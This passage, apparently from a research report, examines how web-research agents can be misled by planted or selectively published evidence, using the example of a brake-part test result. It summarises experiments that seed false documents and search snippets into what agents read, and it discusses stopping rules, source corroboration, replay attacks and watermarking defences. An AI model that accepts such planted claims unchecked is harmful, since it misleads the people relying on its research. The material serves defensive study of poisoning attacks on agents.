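For the model Intern-S1-Pro, using both defences gave 62%, slightly worse than using either alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation.

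### Evidence from other models

The models in *Synthetic Web* date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the three experiments covers the strongest models now available. Related tests suggest that the weakness has persisted in newer models but varies widely between them. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) planted claims in search snippets while agents chose between products or rental listings, which is a different task from writing research reports. Among the responses it analysed, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 took the claim at face value in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of product. Opus 4.8 was also the only model that noticeably detected the manipulation. For beauty products, where each listing included the full ingredients, it checked the claim in 60% of responses.

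The effect of true but distracting evidence also varies between models and benchmarks. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), such evidence lowered the accuracy of Tongyi Deep Research by 17.3 points on one benchmark and raised that of Gemini 3 Flash by 9.3 points on another.

An agent can also appear to resist false evidence because it already knows the answer. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested 12 systems on documents of controlled quality. Several agents with publicly available models answered confidently even when the sources had obvious signs of unreliability. But agents also used what they had learned in training to answer many questions from a standard benchmark correctly when every document they retrieved was wrong. This gives the vehicle maker little protection, because its agent is unlikely to have learned a particular brake part's test result in training.

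### How early stopping limits the chance of a refutation

*DRNoise* also contains a theorem about how likely an agent is to refute a false claim before it stops searching. The theorem begins at the point where the agent has read the claim and has found nothing to rule it out. It makes three assumptions:

- The refutation takes m stages. To refute a distributor's statement that the brake part passed, for example, the agent might have to find the test number, then the laboratory's record for that number, then confirmation that the record covers the current version of the part.
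- Before each search, the agent stops and answers with probability at most s.
- If it does search, it completes at least one further stage with probability at least p.

The worst case is an agent for which both probabilities are exactly at their limits and which never completes more than one stage at a time. On each turn, it stops with probability s, advances with probability (1 − s)p or searches without progress with probability (1 − s)(1 − p). A fruitless search leaves it where it was. With unlimited searches, all that matters at each stage is whether the agent advances before it stops, and the probability of that is

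(1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p)

The agent has to do this m times in a row, so the guaranteed chance of a refutation is

((1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p))^m

Suppose m = 3 and p = 0.5. If s = 0.2, the chance of completing each stage is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and the chance of completing all three is about 30%. If s = 0.05, the chance of completing each stage is 0.475/0.525, or about 90%, and the chance of completing all three is about 74%.

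With a limit of B searches, the guarantee is a sum over the search t at which the agent completes the last stage:

Σ from t = m to B of C(t − 1, m − 1) · ((1 − s)p)^m · ((1 − s)(1 − p))^(t − m)

Here C(t − 1, m − 1) counts the ways to arrange the earlier advances among the earlier searches. With ten searches, the two examples already give about 29% and 71%, so a larger budget would add very little. Better searching helps more but cannot make up for frequent early stopping. Even if every search made progress (p = 1), with s still at 0.2, the guarantee would be 0.8³, or about 51%.

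*DRNoise* uses that last case to show how little we can learn from testing an agent without an opponent. It describes an agent that always finds the right answer when there is no false document and always uses a refutation correctly once it has one. If reading a false claim makes this agent stop with probability 0.2 at each stage, it will still give the false answer about 49% of the time.

The formula gives the minimum chance that an agent meeting the assumptions will find a refutation. The actual chance may be much higher. *DRNoise* did not estimate s or p for any model in its experiments.

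The guarantee also covers only finding a refutation, and an agent that finds one may still give the false answer. If it does so with probability at most ε, and the guaranteed chance of finding a refutation is r, then the overall chance of the false answer is at most 1 − (1 − ε)r. In the better example, where r is 74%, increasing ε from 0 to 0.2 raises this limit from 26% to 41%.

### An agent that does not look for its mistakes

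The theorem guarantees nothing if p is zero, which happens when an agent never searches for the records that would refute the claim. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) shows how an opponent can take advantage of such an agent. "Inattention blindness" is a term from psychology for missing a major change while attending to something else.

Their agent can afford only some of its sensors at each step, so it picks those that seem most useful for its next decision. It does this by trying to minimise

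Σₛ H(s | observations) · Δ(s)

H is the agent's uncertainty about whether s is the true state, and Δ(s) is the difference in value between the best and worst actions in that state. Paying more attention to information that affects a decision is a sensible way to save effort. For instance, a driver watches the car in front because its speed affects when to brake, and pays less attention to cars in other lanes.

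Karabag and colleagues prove that if this sum never exceeds α, the agent's expected loss compared with perfect information is at most α/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. But the agent calculates H from its own beliefs, so if it is certain of something false, H is zero and gives it no reason to check.

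In one example, a defender moves along the top row of an 11 × 11 grid while an attacker approaches from below, trying to reach that row as far from the defender as possible. At each step, the defender can measure either the attacker's horizontal or vertical position. The defender assumes the attacker will play the standard best strategy, which involves no sideways movement early on, so at first it mostly measures the vertical position.

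When the attacker follows that strategy, the defender's average score is −0.958, close to the −0.894 it would get with perfect information. When the attacker moves sideways early instead, the score falls to −2.876. The defender eventually measures the horizontal position, and the readings are usually correct, but at first it treats them as errors because its model predicts that the attacker is still near the middle.

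A research agent could make the same mistake. If it assumes that laboratory listings are honest, it has little reason to test that assumption, and it may dismiss a mechanic's report of a failed part as a misunderstanding. The analogy is limited because the attacker in these games knows what the defender has observed and assumes, while a supplier would rarely know this in such detail. Looking in more places does not fully solve the problem either. In 100 randomly generated games, the attacker gained from the defender's false assumptions even when the defender chose its sensors at random.

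### What a stopping rule must require

Agents often stop searching for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which search agents answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs, and another in which models relied on cues such as the number of turns taken when deciding whether to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that explaining the situation to agents affects when they stop more than it affects which evidence leads them to stop. When the small model Qwen3-8B was told it could answer without evidence, it stopped earlier regardless of what it had found. Other small models, when told how many actions they had left, tended to wait until the last one before answering.

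A stopping rule should therefore run outside the model that does the research. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes that the agent submit a certificate linking its claims to evidence, and that a separate program check the certificate against the task's requirements and an evidence record that the agent cannot alter. How well this protects the agent depends on those requirements.

The stopping rule must require the agent to search for evidence against its answer as well as evidence for it. The auditor in *Harness-Search* (2026) lets an agent stop when its evidence is complete, supports the answer and is consistent. If the agent has read only the false review in the supplier task, that review could pass all three tests, because it names a supplier, states that the supplier met both conditions, and no other evidence contradicts it. Before reporting that the brake part passed, the agent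 should work out what evidence would exist if the part had failed, such as a failed test record or a recall notice, and look for it.

The search has to include assumptions that the agent considers safe, since an agent that checks only where it feels uncertain will miss the errors that Karabag and colleagues describe. It also has to cover evidence that arrives late, because falsehoods introduced just before writing were the most successful in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. If the agent finds a record that contradicts its answer, the rule should require it to explain the conflict or change the answer before it stops. Without that requirement, GPT-5.4 could still have named the supplier whose late delivery it had already found.

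The rule must account for relevant sources that the agent has not read. In an example from *GraphEcho* (2026), an agent has found one source for a claim and one against it. If those are the only sources, the evidence is mixed, but if four more supporting sources remain unread, the full evidence favours the claim. A rule based only on the balance of evidence so far would treat both cases the same.

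Finally, the agent must be able to report that the question remains open. If it has to give an answer when its budget runs out, it can end up accepting a claim only because it hasn't found evidence against it. A cautious agent will sometimes decline to answer even when nobody is trying to mislead it, as happened in the agenda-seeding experiment. But missing out on a sound part costs the vehicle maker far less than buying a failed one.

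## What an agent can establish by observation alone

The agents in those experiments often stopped too early or misjudged evidence they already had. But even an agent that searches thoroughly, reads everything it finds and applies Bayes' rule without error may be unable to learn whether the brake part passed if it only observes. An opponent can arrange for it to see the same pages whether the part passed or failed.

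### Corroboration and independence

To illustrate corroboration with new figures, suppose the supplier has a poor record, so the vehicle maker starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the part passed, a probability of 10%. An honest page reads "passed" 80% of the time if the part passed and 20% of the time if it failed, so each page that reads "passed" multiplies the odds by four. If all five pages read "passed" and are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024, to about 114 to 1, a probability of 99%.

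Pages are independent if, given the truth about the part, an error on one doesn't make an error on another more likely. Suppose the magazine, the distributor and the forum all took their result from one press release. Those three pages then count as one, which leaves three independent sources instead of five. The odds rise by a factor of only 4³, or 64, and the probability is 88%. If all five pages copied the same press release, the probability would be 31%.

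Usually the agent can't be sure whether pages share an origin. If there is an even chance that the three pages are copies, the final odds are about 11 to 1, much closer to the 7 to 1 for copies than to the 114 to 1 for independent pages. The possibility of copying accounts for most of the remaining risk, because three copies would all wrongly read "passed" 20% of the time, while three independent pages would do so less than 1% of the time.

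The possibility that the supplier controls every page does more damage still. The last column of this table assumes a 5% chance of total control, whether or not the part passed:

| Pages read, all "passed" | Probability that the part passed, if all pages are honest and independent | The same, with a 5% chance that the supplier controls them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 51% |
| 5 | 99% | 44% |
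| 10 | over 99.9% | 25% |

After about three pages agree, further agreement makes the agent less confident that the claim is true. Ten honest pages that are each right 80% of the time would all be right only about 11% of the time, so perfect agreement begins to suggest coordination. If one of five pages dissented, that would rule out total control in this model and raise the probability that the claim is true to 88%, from 44% when all five agree. A supplier that understood this would plant a mildly critical page.

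An agent can look for signs that several pages have a common origin, such as shared wording, the same unusual mistake, the same test number or a common owner. If it finds them, it has good reason to count the pages as one source. The absence of such signs is only weak evidence that the pages are independent, because an opponent can easily word each copy differently.

### When the opponent controls too many sources

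Taking a majority vote among sources works only while the opponent controls fewer than half of them. Suppose that honest pages never make mistakes, and that three of the five pages read "passed" and two read "failed". If the opponent controls at most two pages, the part must have passed. If the opponent could control three, either the part passed and a rival planted two false failures, or it failed and the supplier planted three false passes. No way of counting or weighting the pages can tell these explanations apart, because the pages are identical in both cases. The agent can only rely on which explanation seemed more likely beforehand.

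An agent can establish more if it knows which way an opponent would lie. If the supplier is the only opponent and would never plant a false failure, a single "failed" page is enough to establish a failure, however many other pages read "passed". The agent can no longer rely on this inference once a rival has a reason to forge failures.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, give the general condition for working out the true state of a physical system, such as a power grid or water network, when an attacker controls up to s sensors and can make them report anything. An observer can recover the state whatever the attacker does only if it would still be recoverable after removing any 2s sensors.

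The factor of two comes from the same ambiguity as in the vote. Suppose only 2s sensors would give different readings in two possible states of the system. In the first state, the attacker could make s of those sensors give the readings they would give in the second. In the second state, it could make the other s give the readings they would give in the first. The observer would receive the same data in both cases.

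Written out, the condition is that for every non-zero z,

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2s

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states, A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, C describes how the sensors measure the state, and T is the number of rounds of readings. Each "supp" is the set of sensors that detect this difference in one round. The condition therefore requires that, for any two different starting states, more than 2s sensors each detect the difference in at least one round.

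The number of corrupted sensors an observer can tolerate depends on how many sensors bear on the question, not on the total. Suppose a train has three position sensors and two speedometers. Successive position readings reveal its speed, but speed readings never reveal where it started, so only the position sensors can distinguish two trains that move at the same speed from different starting points. To tell them apart, the observer needs more than twice as many position sensors as there are corrupted sensors. With three, it can tolerate one corrupted sensor but not two, even though two is a minority of the five. In the same way, if only three of the five web pages give the test result, the agent can tolerate one forgery.

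Fawzi and colleagues prove that no system can tolerate corruption in half or more of its sensors, and that almost all systems can tolerate the largest whole number below half. They also show that more rounds of readings stop helping once the number of rounds equals the number of variables in the state, which is two for the train, so rereading the same sources can't make up for having too few of them.

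Acting on the system can help when further observation would not. If a controller made the train's speed depend on its position, for example by slowing it near a station, the speedometer readings would also give information about its position. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a controller that can steer the whole state can maximize the number of tolerable corruptions. However, the controller needs readings that the attacker cannot tamper with, and a web agent may have no equivalent.

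When the condition holds, the best method is to look for the state that explains the readings with the fewest corrupted sensors. This search is NP-hard in general, which means no fast method is known for large cases. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors that have them, but it is not guaranteed to tolerate as many corrupted sensors.

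Their analysis assumes noise-free sensors, known dynamics and a fixed set of corrupted sensors. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) addresses attacks on noisy sensors. For web research, the assumption that at most s sources are corrupt is harder to justify. The operator of a power station knows how many sensors it has installed, but anyone can publish more web pages, so an opponent can easily gain a majority if the agent counts pages. Counting organisations is safer because they are harder to create, although the agent may not know who owns them. In either case, the agent can work out what would follow if at most s sources were corrupt, but it cannot confirm that limit from the pages themselves.

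When corrupt data may outnumber honest data, an agent can sometimes still narrow down the possibilities. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) studies methods that return a list of answers instead of one, aiming for at least one to be accurate. The vehicle maker could use a list of three possible manufacturers to decide whom to call, but if a question has only two possible answers, a list containing both does not narrow them down.

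### Learning a rule from corrupted examples

An agent may also want to learn a general rule from records of past tests, such as which kinds of brake part tend to fail. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* studies how much corruption such learning can withstand. In their model, a learner receives examples of parts that passed and parts that failed, and must find a rule that misclassifies less than a share e of each group. With a fixed probability, an adversary replaces each example with anything it chooses. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of cases and the learner's internal state.

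Kearns and Li prove that, for almost any interesting set of possible rules, a learner can get its error below e only if the share of corrupted examples is less than e/(1 + e), however much data or computing power it has. For an error below 10%, the limit is about 9.1% of examples, and for an error below 1%, it is about 0.99%.

The proof constructs two situations that produce the same data. Suppose two rare coatings, red and blue, affect whether a part passes. Under one rule, red parts pass and blue parts fail, and under the other it is the reverse. Each coating accounts for 10% of the passes or failures, whichever group it belongs to. If the first rule is true, 100 genuine records of passes include ten red parts, and an adversary adds ten forged records of blue parts passing. If the second rule is true, the genuine records include ten blue parts, and the adversary adds ten red ones. Either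 way, the learner sees 110 passes, including ten red and ten blue parts. The adversary does the same with the failures. The forgeries make up 10/110 of the records, or 9.1%, and a larger sample would contain the colours in the same proportions.

Random mistakes are much easier to tolerate than deliberate forgeries. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes Angluin and Laird's random noise model, in which each label is wrong with the same probability. Many learning methods can be adapted to work under this model as long as that probability is below one half. Random mistakes average out, but a malicious adversary can concentrate all of its forgeries on the rare cases where two rules differ.

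Learning also requires much more data as corruption approaches the limit. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* shows that the number of examples needed grows roughly as e/Δ² + d/Δ, where Δ is the distance below the limit and d measures how varied the possible rules are. With e at 10%, cutting Δ from one percentage point to a tenth of a point raises the first term from 1,000 to 100,000. These figures omit constant and logarithmic factors, so they show how quickly the requirement grows, not how many records an agent would need.

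The limit can be much stricter if the learner sees only one kind of example, as when a manufacturer publishes its successful tests and keeps its failures private. Kearns and Li consider rules that require a certain combination of yes-or-no features, such as "steel backing and no asbestos". A learner that sees only positive examples and must succeed with high probability can tolerate less than e/(n − 1) corruption, where n is the number of features and e is the error target. For 11 features and an error target of 10%, that is under 1%.

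These are worst-case results. A real supplier does not know the agent's internal state and can't choose which unusual cases will decide the outcome. The results also concern rules learned from many examples, so they do not mean that an agent must be wrong about one part whenever 9.1% of web pages are false. They do show that an agent can't always overcome deliberate forgery by gathering more data.

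### True evidence that someone has selected

An opponent can mislead an agent without publishing anything false. The Alignment Forum's *Filtered evidence* defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In 10,000 flips it lands tails about 100 times, so a reporter who mentions only those flips can make the coin look strongly biased towards tails.

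The right conclusion depends on how the reporter chose what to show. If a reporter mentions every tail in 10,000 coin flips and reports 100 tails, a listener who knows this can conclude that only 1% of the flips were tails, but a listener who mistakes the reports for a random sample will conclude that nearly all of them were. An agent reading a page of successful brake tests therefore needs to know how many tests the supplier ran.

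Evidence that favours a claim can even be a reason to doubt it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* explains that a weak argument from someone who could have chosen a better one suggests that no better one exists. Suppose an ordinary brake part's test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the supplier publishes the best of ten. A published score of 60 is above the average for a single test, but an ordinary part's best score would be 60 or lower only about 0.6% of the time. The agent should therefore suspect that this part is worse than ordinary.

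*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a seller who can hide data about a product but cannot misreport it. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the seller is hiding something, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing. The seller knows this, so the seller's best response is to disclose everything.

Suppose parts have safety scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and every supplier knows its own score. If no supplier published its score, buyers would treat each part as an average 3, so suppliers with a 4 or 5 would gain by publishing. The silent suppliers would then average 2, so those with a 3 would publish. The silent average would fall to 1.5, and those with a 2 would publish too. Buyers can then infer that a silent supplier has a 1.

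This inference does not hold if the supplier may not have run the test. Suppose the part has a 70% chance of passing, as originally estimated, and the supplier would publish a pass but hide a failure. If the supplier certainly ran the test, silence means the part failed. If there is only a 60% chance that it ran the test, silence lowers the probability that the part would pass from 70% to 48%, and at a 95% chance, to about 10%. The agent therefore has to establish whether a test took place before it can infer much from a missing result.

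A web agent faces two further problems. It may miss a result that the supplier did publish, for example because the site blocked its request. The supplier can also forge a passing result on the open web, which Milgrom's model does not allow. Treating a missing result as a bad sign works best where the law requires a test and an independent register records it.

Other interested parties may help, but only under certain conditions. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) finds that a sophisticated reader who knows what information is relevant and what each party wants may not need competing sources. For a less informed reader, competition generally doesn't bring out everything relevant, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A rival manufacturer that stands to gain from publicising a failed brake test is therefore more useful than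 a second distributor that wants to sell the same part.

In laboratory experiments by Jin (2015), participants with private information disclosed favourable results and withheld less favourable ones. Other participants, who had to interpret this silence, were not sceptical enough of it unless they received repeated feedback. An agent that researches a supplier once and never learns whether its conclusion was correct gets no such feedback.

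Even an ideal reasoner would struggle to handle filtered evidence perfectly. When a source reports a fact, the agent learns both the fact and that the source chose to report it. To interpret that choice, the agent needs to know why the source made it, which in the worst case would mean predicting everything the source will ever say. Including a correct model of the source among the agent's hypotheses does not by itself remove this problem. In practice, the agent can only compare a few plausible reporting rules, such as "publishes every test" and "publishes only passes", and say in its report when the answer depends on which rule is right.

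### Giving less weight to evidence that others can manipulate

Real opponents adjust to what agents trust, but the discussion so far has assumed that an opponent's behaviour stays fixed while the agent reads. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a decision-maker can sometimes get better answers by committing in advance to give manipulable evidence less weight than it seems to deserve.

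One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites. Each site has a true relevance, η, and an ability or willingness to game the ranking, γ. The search engine cannot see either one. It sees only the site's observable content, x, and gives it a score Y:

Y = βx + β₀

x = η + mβγ

The weight β is how strongly the score responds to the content, β₀ is a constant adjustment, and m is how easy the content is to manipulate. A higher β gives every site more reason to game the ranking. Because some sites are better at gaming it than others, x becomes a poorer guide to η.

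Without manipulation, the best weight would be 1. If an engine used this weight, sites would respond, and the engine would measure the relationship again and lower the weight. It could repeat this until the weight was the best one for the data that the weight produced. In Frankel and Kartik's worked example, where η and γ are uncorrelated and both variances and m equal 1, this process settles at about 0.68, but the best weight to commit to is about 0.59.

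If the engine sets β₀ as well as it can, its average squared error in this example is (1 − β)² + β⁴, which gives these results:

| Policy | Weight β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the content | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assume nobody manipulates it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Adjust until the weight fits the data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

At a weight of 0.68, the engine already makes the best use of its data, so lowering the weight slightly does very little harm. It also reduces manipulation and makes the data more informative, and near 0.68 that gain is larger than the harm.

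The commitment is hard to keep. Once site owners have responded to a weight of 0.59, their content is more reliable, and the engine could rank more accurately that day by raising the weight to 0.74. If site owners expect this, they will manipulate more and the benefit disappears. An agent that always weighs evidence as well as it can for the case at hand cannot make this commitment, but a designer could fix the weight in software that the agent cannot change during an investigation.

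The result does not justify ignoring manipulable evidence, because when relevance and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is at least about 79% of the one the adjustment process reaches. The result applies only when the decision-maker is important enough that others respond to its policy. A single vehicle maker's agent probably isn't, but a research product with millions of users may be. The result also depends on sites differing in their ability to game the engine, because if every site inflated its content by the same amount, the engine could subtract that amount.

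The result can reverse if the decision-maker values gaming ability. For example, a university might want students who are good at preparing for exams because that skill also helps them in later courses. In the worked example, once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the decision-maker wants to measure, the best weight is higher than the kind of adjustment that gave 0.68 would produce for the same goal.

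*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies another possible benefit, which does not depend on reducing manipulation. Giving less weight to a feature that correlates with quality without causing it can make people compete harder on the features that do cause it, where high-quality participants have a cost advantage. For brake parts, discounting polished marketing could encourage suppliers to spend more on the parts themselves.

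### Recordings of normal readings

In a replay attack, an opponent records genuine readings while everything is normal and plays them back later to hide a change. The recorded data have the right format and values, and realistic noise, because they were once real. Control engineers have treated replay as a security problem since at least 2009, when Sinopoli co-wrote the conference paper *Secure control against replay attacks*.

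The argument that Fawzi and colleagues use for corrupted sensors also explains why replay is hard to detect. Suppose a machine is either running normally with accurate sensors or overheating while an opponent replays an hour of normal readings. If the opponent controls every sensor that would reveal the overheating, the observer can receive the same data in both cases, and more careful analysis of that data cannot distinguish them.

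A passive observer can sometimes catch a replay through luck or good records. If it stored the original readings, it may notice that the noise repeats exactly, although the opponent could avoid this by using an older recording or altering it slightly. Outside events can also expose a recording. For example, if it is raining and a camera feed shows dry ground, the feed is probably not live. But the observer has to wait for an event that the opponent did not expect and cannot add to the recording.

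A supplier can do something similar with documents. It could keep serving a genuine laboratory page from before the brake part was redesigned, with a real test number and passing result. Other pages that copied the result would match it, and the laboratory could confirm that the test took place. An agent that only reads may be unable to discover that the result no longer applies, but one that can send its own input can check whether the response reflects that input.

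## Testing a source that may be lying

A recording cannot include anything that happened after it was made. If the vehicle maker suspects that a laboratory's page about the brake part is out of date, its agent could ask the laboratory to photograph the part on the test rig next to a card with six random digits. If the digits appear in the photograph, somebody took it after receiving the request. Cryptographers call such a number a nonce.

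The nonce shows that the photograph is new, but the laboratory could still put the card beside a different part or report a false result. A random input is a stronger test if it affects the quantity the source has to report, because then nobody can invent a believable answer without knowing the input. Control engineers have developed tests like this for industrial machines.

### Secret variation in a machine's commands

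In a control system, a controller reads sensors and sends commands to a machine or process. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes how the Stuxnet worm used a replay attack in 2010 at a uranium enrichment facility in Iran. Before each attack, the worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while it destroyed the centrifuges.

In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a countermeasure that engineers now call physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands and checks whether the sensor readings reflect it. A recording would reflect the plant's response to an old signal instead. Although the added signal disturbs the plant, this counts as probing because it doesn't change the sensors, which are the sources.

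Satchidanandan and Kumar use a plant with a single variable, such as temperature, to explain why the signal has to be secret:

x[t+1] = a·x[t] + b·u[t] + w[t+1]

Here x is the temperature, u is the command, a and b are constants, and w is random noise with variance W. Without a watermark, each command depends only on the readings the controller has received. An attacker who supplies those readings and knows the controller's rule can work out every command, simulate a healthy plant with noise of the right size, and report the simulated temperatures. The controller cannot detect this because the simulated noise could have been real.

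Now suppose the controller adds a random amount e, with variance E, to each command and keeps it private. From each new reading, it subtracts what the previous reading and the ordinary part of the command would predict. If the readings are honest, the remainder is b·e + w and should pass two tests:

- The average square of the remainder is b²E + W.
- After the controller also subtracts b·e, the average square is W.

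If b and both variances equal 1, the two averages should be 2 and 1. A replayed recording contains an old watermark, so its first average is still 2. Subtracting the current watermark adds variation instead of removing it, so its second average is 3. The attacker could send smoother readings, but lowering the second average to 1 would require removing all the variation, which would lower the first to 0.

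Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if readings from a stable plant pass both tests indefinitely, their long-run average squared difference from the true values is zero, even if the attacker controls every sensor. Brief lies can still go undetected, because their effect on that average shrinks to zero over time. The proof also assumes that the plant is linear, that the controller knows its constants, and that the devices carrying out the commands have not been compromised.

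### The detector and its cost

Real plants have many sensors, and each is somewhat noisy. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, describe the detector that engineers commonly use. A Kalman filter, a standard forecasting method, predicts the next readings from past readings and commands. The detector takes the prediction errors z and adds up

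g = Σ zᵀ S⁻¹ z

over the last few steps. S is the covariance of the errors in normal operation, and dividing by it puts precise and noisy sensors on the same scale. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold.

During a replay, the prediction includes the plant's response to the current watermark but the recording does not, so the prediction errors grow. The extra variance in these errors is proportional to the watermark's variance. Without a watermark, under several common control rules, the detector eventually raises alarms no more often during a replay than at any other time.

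A stronger watermark makes replays easier to detect but disturbs the plant more. In the one-variable example, the plant's average squared deviation from its target is proportional to W + b²E, so a watermark as strong as the noise doubles it. A watermark with a tenth of that variance adds 10%, but a replay then raises the second test's average from 1 to 1.2 instead of to 3. To keep false alarms and missed replays at 1% each, the controller would need about 1,300 readings instead of about 40.

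Watermarks in published simulations raise control cost by fairly large amounts. One in *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) raised a standard measure of this cost by 40%, and Weerakkody and colleagues tried increases of 10% to 100% in a simulated system of four water tanks. Later designs try to make the increase smaller. *DynaMark* (2025) describes watermarks that run periodically or only in response to recent prediction errors, and its own method uses machine learning to adjust the watermark's strength.

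*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) tests watermarking on camera images, which no simple equation can predict. In their simulation, a camera guided a robot arm to a target while a human arm moved nearby. A neural network learned to predict how a compressed version of the image would change after each command. The detector caught none of 30 replays without a watermark and 29 of 30 with one, after a median delay of 1.23 seconds.

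The watermark also caused false alarms in 6 of 30 episodes with no attack, compared with none before it was added. At these rates, if one episode in 100 involved a replay, about 95% of alarms would be false. That may be acceptable when responding to a false alarm causes little disruption. The researchers connected the alarm to an automatic stop. In a separate test, the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 of 30 attacks without the stop and in none with it. But a research agent that rejected honest laboratories as often as this alarm misfired would lose much of its evidence.

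### Attacks that survive watermarking

Watermarking fails if the attacker can read the commands. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) shows that the original detector misses an attacker who intercepts both commands and readings. The attacker compares them over time to learn how the plant responds, separates the watermark from the ordinary command, and sends false readings that include the expected response to the watermark. Encrypting the commands can prevent this.

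The random numbers must also be hard to predict. Weerakkody and colleagues explain that an insider who knows the plant could estimate past watermarks from old records. If a simple random-number generator produced them, the insider could then work out the generator's settings and predict every future watermark. An agent that always draws its test questions from the same short list has a similar weakness.

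Other attackers leave the watermark in the readings. They push the plant off course and subtract only the effect of that push from the genuine readings. The altered readings still respond correctly to the controller's secret signal, so the test does not detect the attack.

Weerakkody and colleagues propose defending against this attack with a "moving target", an extra component attached to the plant whose behaviour keeps changing according to a secret key. To hide tampering with the plant, the attacker would have to forge the component's readings too, without knowing how it currently behaves. In the water-tank simulation, an attacker who knew the changing settings could add 5 volts to the pump commands undetected, but one who knew only their statistical distribution was detected when adding 0.2 volts.

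### Random questions and fixed proofs

Computer scientists have studied how much a questioner gains by asking unpredictable questions when the other side will give any answer that might persuade. They call the questioner the verifier, which has limited computing time, and the other side the prover, which has unlimited computing time.

The simplest case is a fixed, written proof. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that the verifier can check quickly. One example is whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour, where the proof is a map coloured that way.

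In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover questions that depend on random choices. An honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

In a standard illustration, a prover tries to convince a colour-blind verifier that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The verifier shows the balls, hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. The prover can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

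The coin toss must be secret, because a prover that saw the verifier's hands in a mirror could pass with identical balls. It must also be random, because a prover that could predict every question could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the verifier would be reading a fixed proof again. Even a successful test shows only that the prover can tell the balls apart, which it might do by a scratch on one of them rather than by colour.

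Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs can establish exactly the claims in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, such as deciding whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger, although nobody has proved this.

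The method behind the result is the sum-check protocol. For example, suppose f(x, y) = x + 2xy, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values of f are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which add up to 4, but the prover claims that they add up to 5.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of y, with x left as a variable. The true answer is 4x, which gives 0 + 4 = 4 when x is 0 and 1. To support its claim of 5, the prover has to give a different answer, such as 5x.
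2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. The prover must now defend a sum of 35, when the true sum is 28.
3. The prover gives a false formula in y to support the 35. The verifier picks a random y and computes f(7, y) itself to check it.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so in each round the liar avoids detection only if the verifier happens to pick the crossing point. With n variables, the verifier needs n rounds of questions instead of adding up 2ⁿ values.

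### Questioning two provers separately

A verifier can check more with two provers than with one, as long as the provers cannot communicate during questioning. Suppose a prover claims that a map can be three-coloured, and the verifier wants to check this without reading the whole map. If the verifier asks a single liar for the colours of two neighbouring countries, the liar can name two different colours every time.

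With two provers, the verifier picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the countries on either side. It asks the second prover for the colour of just one of those countries, also picked at random. The second prover does not know which border the verifier picked, so its answers must follow a single colouring of the map. If no valid colouring exists, that colouring gives the same colour to both countries on at least one border. When the verifier picks that border, the first prover must either give the same colour for both countries or contradict the second prover's colouring of at least one of them.

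On a map with 100 borders, each round has at least a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the lie, so the liars have less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds undetected. They can agree on a story beforehand, but questioning them separately keeps them from changing it as the verifier checks it piece by piece.

Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that two isolated provers can establish every claim in NEXP. This class is provably larger than NP and includes claims whose written proofs are exponentially long, too long to read in practice.

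The assumptions behind these results don't hold for real sources. Two websites may have the same owner, and two distributors can phone each other between questions. A laboratory is unlikely to answer a thousand questions from a stranger, and even an honest laboratory sometimes makes mistakes.

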